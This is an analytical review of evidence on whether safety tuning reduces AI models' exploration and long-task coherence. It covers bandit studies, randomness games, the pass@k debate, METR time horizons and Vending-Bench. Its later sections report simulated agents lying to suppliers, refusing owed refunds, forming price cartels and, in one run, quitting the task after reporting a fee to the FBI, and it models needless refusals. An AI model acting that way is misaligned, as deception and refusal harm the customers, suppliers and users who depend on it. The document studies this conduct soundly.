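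The models' written reasoning is better evidence. The model rewarded for matching UCB's choices ended up citing the UCB formula with $\ln(N(a)+1)$ in place of $\ln t$. For an arm that has been pulled once, with $C = 0.5$, UCB's bonus grows from 0.87 at turn 20 to 1.19 by turn 300, which increasingly favors pulling the arm again. In the model's version, the bonus stays at 0.42 until the next pull, which may never come. The model still got a good reward with the wrong formula, because UCB itself makes mostly greedy choices late in a game and a model can match those without exploring.

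Some apparent exploration failures had other causes. A model that learned UCB by SFT on bandits with no negative payoffs did badly when payoffs could be negative, because it made arithmetic errors. None of this bandit training involved safety. The models had already gone through ordinary post-training, and teaching them to win at bandits made them greedier.

### Base and aligned models compared

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, made the most direct comparison of base models with their tuned counterparts. They tested five versions of Llama 3.1 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and Tulu 3 after each of its three training stages (SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning).

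In the first test, each model was asked repeatedly for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models spread their choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. The tuned models preferred 7 much more strongly, and their answers were roughly ten or more times further from uniform. When the tuned models were asked for ten numbers at once, their answers looked more even, partly because they avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of ten usually has about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. For every tuned model, a sequence without repeats was the most common result.

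Predictability matters little when a program can supply random numbers, so West and Potts also tested games in which an opponent exploits it. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, it searched the spot where the model was most likely to hide. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would average 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek.

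| Llama 3.1 version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model ranks first in every column. The three Tulu rows show successive stages of one training recipe, and SFT and DPO account for most of the loss. The final reinforcement learning stage never lowered a score by more than about five points. Olmo 3's Instruct line also lost most of its variety during SFT and DPO.

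The evidence on scale is mixed. Meta's Instruct model trailed its base model in rock-paper-scissors by 15 points at 8 billion parameters and by 35 at 70 billion, and its gap in hide-and-seek grew from 47 points to 89, as critics of safety tuning would predict. But Tulu's gap stayed at about 19 points in rock-paper-scissors and shrank from 89 to 85 in hide-and-seek, so the growth seems to depend on the tuning recipe. In the single-number test, the larger models were less random than the smaller ones even before tuning.

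These comparisons cover whole training recipes, in which safety examples are only one part. Tulu 3's developers also trained an SFT model without the safety data, but West and Potts did not include it. Running it through the same games would show how much of the first drop came from the safety examples.

It is also unclear how much this matters for exploration. An agent with a strong habit of playing rock could still investigate a broken program methodically. The tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do when they stick with a move that worked. This is the result closest to greedy play, and the base models showed no consistent pattern like it.

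West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by three of the 70-billion-parameter models. The base model's poems were judged the most original in all four contests but the most pleasant in none. Readers' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Preference tuning on judgments like these would reward pleasant poems, even if no rater saw a harmful request.

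### The pass@k dispute

Sampling many answers to a mathematics problem is also a form of exploration, and a program can check whether any of them is correct. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) widens or narrows the set of problems a model can solve this way.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better on the first try, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate within 128 tries was about 9 percentage points higher than the trained model's. On AIME 2024, the base model could also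 solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

A model that tries a thousand times will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$, so low entropy explains only part of the gap.

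The exact optimum for right-or-wrong rewards cannot lower pass@k, so the drop must come from how training works in practice. Two papers from 2026 suggest that much of the training effort goes to the wrong problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that when every answer in a GRPO group fails, each answer's reward equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problems that are too hard for it.

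*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the problems that do produce a signal. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, it is practically certain to solve it within 256 tries. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. By contrast, for a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries, doubling the success rate would raise pass@256 from 23% to 40%.

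The paper goes a little too far in treating a problem as finished once one of eight attempts succeeds. A problem with a true success rate of 1% will sometimes be solved in eight attempts, yet its pass@256 is only 92%. The paper's training run still supports its argument. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

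ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, argued against the pessimists that longer training finds solutions the base model does not. The figures from epochs 5 to 20 show that length alone is not enough. Another experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues provides better evidence for the optimistic side. They updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their set-up scores a wrong answer −1, so even eight failures can push the model away from the answers it just tried, whereas under GRPO the same eight failures would give no learning signal.

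They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average will fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the narrowing to SFT. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to it with or without SFT first. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K without SFT, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. SFT cannot explain the mathematics results of Yue's team, who applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The two findings may still be compatible, because Bansal's team stopped at 32 tries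 and a base model can need hundreds to catch up.

In tests on five models by Cai, Fang and colleagues, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 points, while their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds of their method, the model trained first on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of its ability, then with GRPO. The new solutions therefore came initially from a teacher, which fits Yue's finding that imitating a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve.

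*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) eliminated the loss at large $k$ by adding a reward for answers unlike the others in their group.

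The reward in all these experiments came from checking answers, and a mathematics model with no safety tuning can lose coverage in this way. A drop in pass@k after post-training is therefore poor evidence against safety tuning, whichever side is right about new abilities.

### Games with unknown rules

Unlike a bandit player, who knows the options and the goal, a player of ARC-AGI-3 gets no instructions and has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched this set of turn-based games in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two set-ups, as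 *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports.

The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. At low reasoning effort, the adapted set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The Decoder reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official set-up, and attributed the score to the loss of the model's reasoning after each action. A low score on this test can therefore mean that a model lost track of what it had discovered, and the March results may have understated how well models explored.

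With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had recorded these medians in tests of about 500 members of the public. It had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

The same model also had extensive alignment training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it the company's most aligned model and describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model can thus stay within set limits and still explore an unfamiliar game more efficiently than most people, so alignment training does not leave models generally unable to explore.

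This result does not show that safety tuning left performance unharmed. OpenAI changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and an otherwise identical model without the safety tuning might have needed even fewer actions. Action counts could reveal such a difference, but scores near 100% could not. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, so a player can reliably learn what an action does by trying it.

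### Research work

Research seldom gives such clear feedback. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

A follow-up that November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 65%, despite its perfect score on the adapted games. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

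Relying on a first attempt is a failure of exploratory action, and it is the best current evidence that models still explore too little in open-ended work. It doesn't show that safety tuning is responsible, because Epoch had no version of either model without that tuning. Reward training could produce the same habit, since a model that has learned mostly from tasks with a checkable answer has had little practice rejecting a plausible result and looking for a better one.

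Poor judgment may matter as much as a reluctance to search. The models in Epoch's test also preferred their own output to better human work. Making a model try more things would not be enough, because a better second attempt helps only if the model can recognise that it is better.

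## Measurements of how long models stay on task

An agent doing research has to choose good steps and carry out hundreds of them without losing track of what it is doing. Because errors compound, a small effect of safety tuning on each step, good or bad, could make a large difference over a long task.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then finishes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, and the length it completes half the time is

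$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a model has a 50% chance of completing $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps without an error. That is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks hide progress. A gain of 0.9 percentage points looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

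When errors are rare, $H$ is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles $H$. This is a reason to expect tuning for reliability to help coherence. Post-training makes a model choose its most probable option more often, and if that option is usually right, the model makes fewer errors.

Needless refusals shorten the tasks a reliable agent can complete by a larger proportion than they do for an unreliable one. If any mistake or refusal ends the task, an agent that makes one mistake per 100 steps has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it also refuses one harmless step in 1,000, that length drops to 63 steps. For an agent that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps, the same refusal rate cuts the length from 693 steps to 346. Critics who say that more capable models lose more could be right in this sense even if refusals never become more frequent, and a benchmark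 of short questions would not reveal the loss. Over-refusal would have to fall as fast as other errors to keep the proportional loss constant.

Real agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent makes an error on a share $\varepsilon$ of its steps and repairs a share $c$ of those errors, the task length it can complete half the time is roughly $0.69/[\varepsilon(1-c)]$ steps. With one error per 100 steps and 90% of errors repaired, that length is about 690 steps, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Repair often requires trying a different approach, so coherence depends partly on exploration. If tuning narrowed the range of approaches an agent tries and lowered its repair rate from 90% to 80%, this length would halve unless the error rate also halved.

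### How a model's own errors affect it

Sinha's team tested whether step accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

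One study tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the models became less accurate as they went on. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

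Changing the temperature did not alter this pattern. This casts some doubt on the idea that narrower sampling alone would make an agent steadier, because it suggests that many mistakes were the model's most likely outputs rather than chance results of sampling.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's answers from earlier turns with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the input. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

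Larger models lasted many more turns. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, so greater size largely solved the problem with long inputs. But the same models still showed self-conditioning, getting worse as the researchers added errors to the record.

With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task rather than continue the text, or the models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier thoughts. The second explanation looks better supported. Qwen3 uses the same parameters with thinking on or off, so reinforcement learning cannot have fully removed the tendency to make more errors after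 earlier ones, and the thoughts that the researchers read did not refer to earlier answers.

Remedies that needed fewer resources were less effective. Asking models to check their previous total before continuing improved Gemma3's accuracy early on, but the checks used up the available input length and accuracy collapsed sooner. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

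The researchers also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among models available in 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-accuracy formula, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake per 10,000 additions. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 completed no more than six.

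None of these experiments varied safety tuning, but they suggest one way it could damage coherence. DirectRefusal, the dataset that produced the largest safety tax, trained a model to think for only one short sentence. If a model did the same in a long task, it would lose the written reasoning that protects it from its own errors. Safety data with full reasoning, such as SafeChain, should not have this effect. Researchers could also use Sinha's method to test whether earlier refusals make later ones more likely, by putting needless refusals into the record in place of wrong totals.

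Adding numbers is much simpler than running a project, and the researchers say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for real work. They also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating a mistake until the run was lost. These figures are rough because they rely on other people's annotations. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it has no better idea, which would be a failure of exploration.

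### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model that fails at a long task may fail in the same way every time or differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

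Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a value of 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported software bugs, they scored the result by which unit tests the new code passed. If an agent passes a test in a fraction $q$ of its attempts, the split is

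$$1-q = (1-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

If the agent passes a test 90% of the time, its error on that test is 0.10. Variance makes up 0.09 of that error, so the error-incoherence is 90%. If the agent never passes a test, its error is 1 and all of it is bias, so the error-incoherence is 0%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, the models' errors became more inconsistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could also explain this, because models think longer about hard questions, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially less consistent. The same held for SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

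Giving models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning is therefore more likely a sign that the model is uncertain or has gone wrong on that attempt than a cause of inconsistency. Cutting the reasoning short would not fix the underlying problem.

Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors on every group of questions. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance falls from 0.4 to 0.2, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

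They saw something similar when they trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Bigger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move toward it steadily. This experiment is the closest the study comes to testing long-horizon coherence, but the networks were not language models and had only one simple goal.

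Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion is broader than their tasks can support. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, which the researchers needed in order to calculate bias, but this leaves out cases where a developer rewards the wrong thing. They acknowledge this and say that bias could come to dominate in such cases as models improve.

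The measure has a more basic problem for long-horizon coherence, because it compares separate attempts, whereas an agent loses coherence within a single attempt. An agent that builds a website in a different style on each attempt may still follow its plan every time. Another may forget its instructions at the same point in every run, and the measure would score its errors as fully coherent.

The measure also penalises the inconsistency that makes another attempt worthwhile. Half of the error of the hypothetical model A, which solves every problem half the time, is variance, while none of model B's is, because B always fails on the same problems. Only A gains from further attempts. Diversity collapse would therefore improve a model's score on this measure while making further attempts less useful. Safety tuning could have a worse version of this effect, because an agent that always refuses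 a harmless task has no variance on that task.

Averaging reduces variance well when it is possible. In a test with o4-mini on science questions, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and did not change the bias. An agent usually cannot do this, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged. Averaging also fails when the attempts share a mistake, which may be why Sinha's team saw only marginal gains from majority voting on the running total.

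When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. Across such questions, the models' answers varied more when they reasoned for longer. Whatever safety tuning Sonnet 4 had received had not produced one fixed answer to this question, which such tuning might be expected to cover.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates this by paying professionals to do the tasks, running the model six times on each, and fitting a curve that relates the model's success to the human time.

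An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours, not to how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The people timed are new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who knows the project.

The original tasks ranged from 1 second to 16 hours and came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR also requires that a task can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes another problem, and a model would do badly at this if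 it didn't keep track of what it had already tried.

| Published by METR | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best model at the time | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The increase from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. METR's original analysis of 2019 to 2025 found one every 7 months. The November figure uses new and harder tasks with checkable answers, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

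Time-horizon estimates for individual models are quite uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The older suite had few tasks long enough to test such a model. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The post did not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself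 wrong.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people also don't add equal difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth in time horizons somewhat less impressive, but the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the growth since then has been over the harder range.

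METR's results also show that the step-reliability formula describes these tasks poorly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused the failures and each attempt had an even chance of success, all six attempts would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, not the observed two thirds. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore came from tasks that it could not do, or could do only rarely, and the growth in horizons reflects new skills as well as steadier work. But coherence must also have improved enough to support longer tasks, because even a highly skilled agent could not finish a 27-hour debugging task if it lost track of what it was doing.

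Models do worse on other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch found that models showed similarly weak judgment on its own staff's tasks.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies with METR-style horizons that he extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. These gaps, factors of 133 and 177,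 shrank to 33 and 41 when he matched the models more closely.

The gap is evidence that well-specified tasks overstate the models' abilities. It is weaker evidence about coherence, because an agent can fail at a short, messy task by misunderstanding what its user wanted. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew from June to October, though much more slowly than extrapolated. By both kinds of measurement, models were completing longer tasks than before.

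### Whether safety tuning slowed the rise

Developers continued to safety-tune their models, including GPT-6 Astra, throughout this period, and the models still became more coherent. Safety tuning therefore does not make long work impossible.

A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed in the trend. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, losing a quarter of the horizon would set a model back by only a month and a half, and losing half would set it back by 3.6 months. Neither loss could be detected with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. The measurements also don't separate a loss of coherence from refusals. Some of METR's tasks involve cybersecurity, and a model that declined those would get a shorter horizon even if it had stayed coherent.

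Showing that safety tuning makes a model worse at staying on task would require comparing the same model with and without the tuning on the same long tasks. METR's public time horizons are for released models, and neither Sinha's nor Hägele's experiments included a copy without safety tuning. Such a comparison would avoid much of the uncertainty in METR's figures, because an error in how long a task takes a human would affect both copies in the same way.

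A large loss would be easy to detect. Under the constant-accuracy formula, if safety tuning halved the horizon, the tuned copy would succeed 25% of the time on tasks where its counterpart succeeded 50% of the time. Testing each copy on around 30 separate tasks, roughly as many long tasks as METR had in January 2026, should reveal that difference. If the horizon shrank by a tenth, the success rate would fall only from 50% to 46%, and detecting that reliably would take well over a thousand tasks. Such a test would also miss an agent that finished the job by ignoring a limit set at the start. Simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench can reveal this kind of lapse.

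## Agent tests that compare restraint with results

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI models run small businesses, built Vending-Bench to measure long-horizon coherence on work whose individual steps are easy. In the simulation, an agent manages a vending machine for months. It deals with suppliers, customers and sometimes competitors, so its emails and notes also show how honestly it behaved. Comparing agents' conduct with their earnings is a rough test of whether restraint reduces what they earn.

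### The original Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model looked for wholesalers with a search engine, ordered by email, and told a sub-agent to stock the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually used about 25 million tokens. The context window held only the latest 30,000 tokens, so the model had to keep anything older in notes. Its score was its net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at cost.

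Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task for five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales. Most failures, in both strong and weak models, began with a misread delivery date. The agent assumed that an order had arrived on the morning it was due, told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and got an error because the goods came later that day. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused to carry on. A count of refusals would include this run, although safety tuning was not the obvious cause.

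Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents failed because their memory had filled up. Sonnet stopped selling on day 102 on average, 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, 24 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111, the correlation is about 0.81. Even the higher correlation would not prove that a full memory causes failure, because an agent that does less each day reaches both dates later.

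In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, so it was not failing for lack of memory. Long input may still have hurt it, as it hurt the models that Sinha's team tested on keeping running totals.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the task to a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries run late, trusted wholesalers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs, or six for the models tested in late September.

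GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench leaderboard in September 2026 with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The leaderboard margins are $1,074 for Astra and $2,094 for Opus 5. The $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is therefore meaningless, and even Astra's lead over Opus 5 is less than twice their combined margin. All of these results are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI.

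According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at low prices. Steady tool use is close to what long-horizon coherence means. Getting low prices depends on finding good suppliers and bargaining with them, and lying can help with that.

According to the system prompt, the agent will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" and its primary goal is to maximise profit. Every refund it pays lowers its score, while a lie has no effect on the score unless somebody in the simulation reacts. A model could follow its plan perfectly for a year and still get a lower score because it paid its customers what it owed them. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

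### Whether honesty costs money

Andon's staff also read the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. They count a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

The table lists each model's balance alongside its observed conduct. It also draws on two earlier Andon Labs posts, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct comes from Arena, a version where several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

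| Model | Conduct reported by Andon Labs | Average balance, single-agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for; no collusion | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cartels, lies about paying refunds, pressure on rivals | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds; no collusion | $10,537 |
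| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds; rejected collusion about 30 times | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cartels, lies to suppliers and about refunds | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices; never accepted collusion in five Arena games | $7,524 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Some price-fixing; no other deception found | Well below Opus 4.7 |

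Both honest and dishonest models appear near the top and bottom of the table. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model and did not lie. GPT-6 Sol, which deceived suppliers, earned about $1,100 less, a gap roughly equal to Astra's own margin.

The cartels cannot have raised these balances, because these runs had no competitors to collude with. The only misconduct that could have raised them was toward suppliers and customers. Refusing refunds seems to have added fairly little. Radio Royal reports that Opus 4.6 credited "refund avoidance" with saving it hundreds of dollars, which is small compared with the $7,500 gap between its balance and Astra's.

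Lying to suppliers could be worth more. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the false price, a saving of $350 per thousand sodas. In another run, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and claimed that a previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

An honest copy of Opus 5.5 would probably earn somewhat less than the real one. But differences in skill between models affect earnings more than these examples suggest lying does, so a ranking of released models cannot show how much money honesty costs. The ranking also cannot isolate the effect of safety tuning, because no two models in the table differ only in that. Andon could measure the cost of honesty, though not of safety tuning, by running the same model with and without a line in the prompt that forbids lying and requires refunds.

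### The cleaner model that earned less

Critics of safety tuning could point to Opus 4.8, which behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs found that it still fixed prices, though less often, but showed none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Andon Labs' post, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", also reports that it did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

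The causes that Andon lists have little to do with scruples:

- It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".
- It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained.
- It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

One run's membership fee alone cost more than ten times the "hundreds of dollars" that Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved by avoiding refunds.

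Part of Opus 4.8's weaker performance was a memory problem. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of context more often and condensed its history more than twice as often. When Andon lowered the setting from "Max" to "High", the same model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Safety tuning cannot explain that part of the gap, because the model's parameters were the same at both settings.

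Alignment training might explain why Opus 4.8 fell for scams and bargained weakly, since a model trained to be agreeable and assume good faith could plausibly tell fewer lies and also believe more of them. It would not explain why the model left the vending machine empty. This remains a guess because Andon had no version of Opus 4.8 with different alignment training for comparison.

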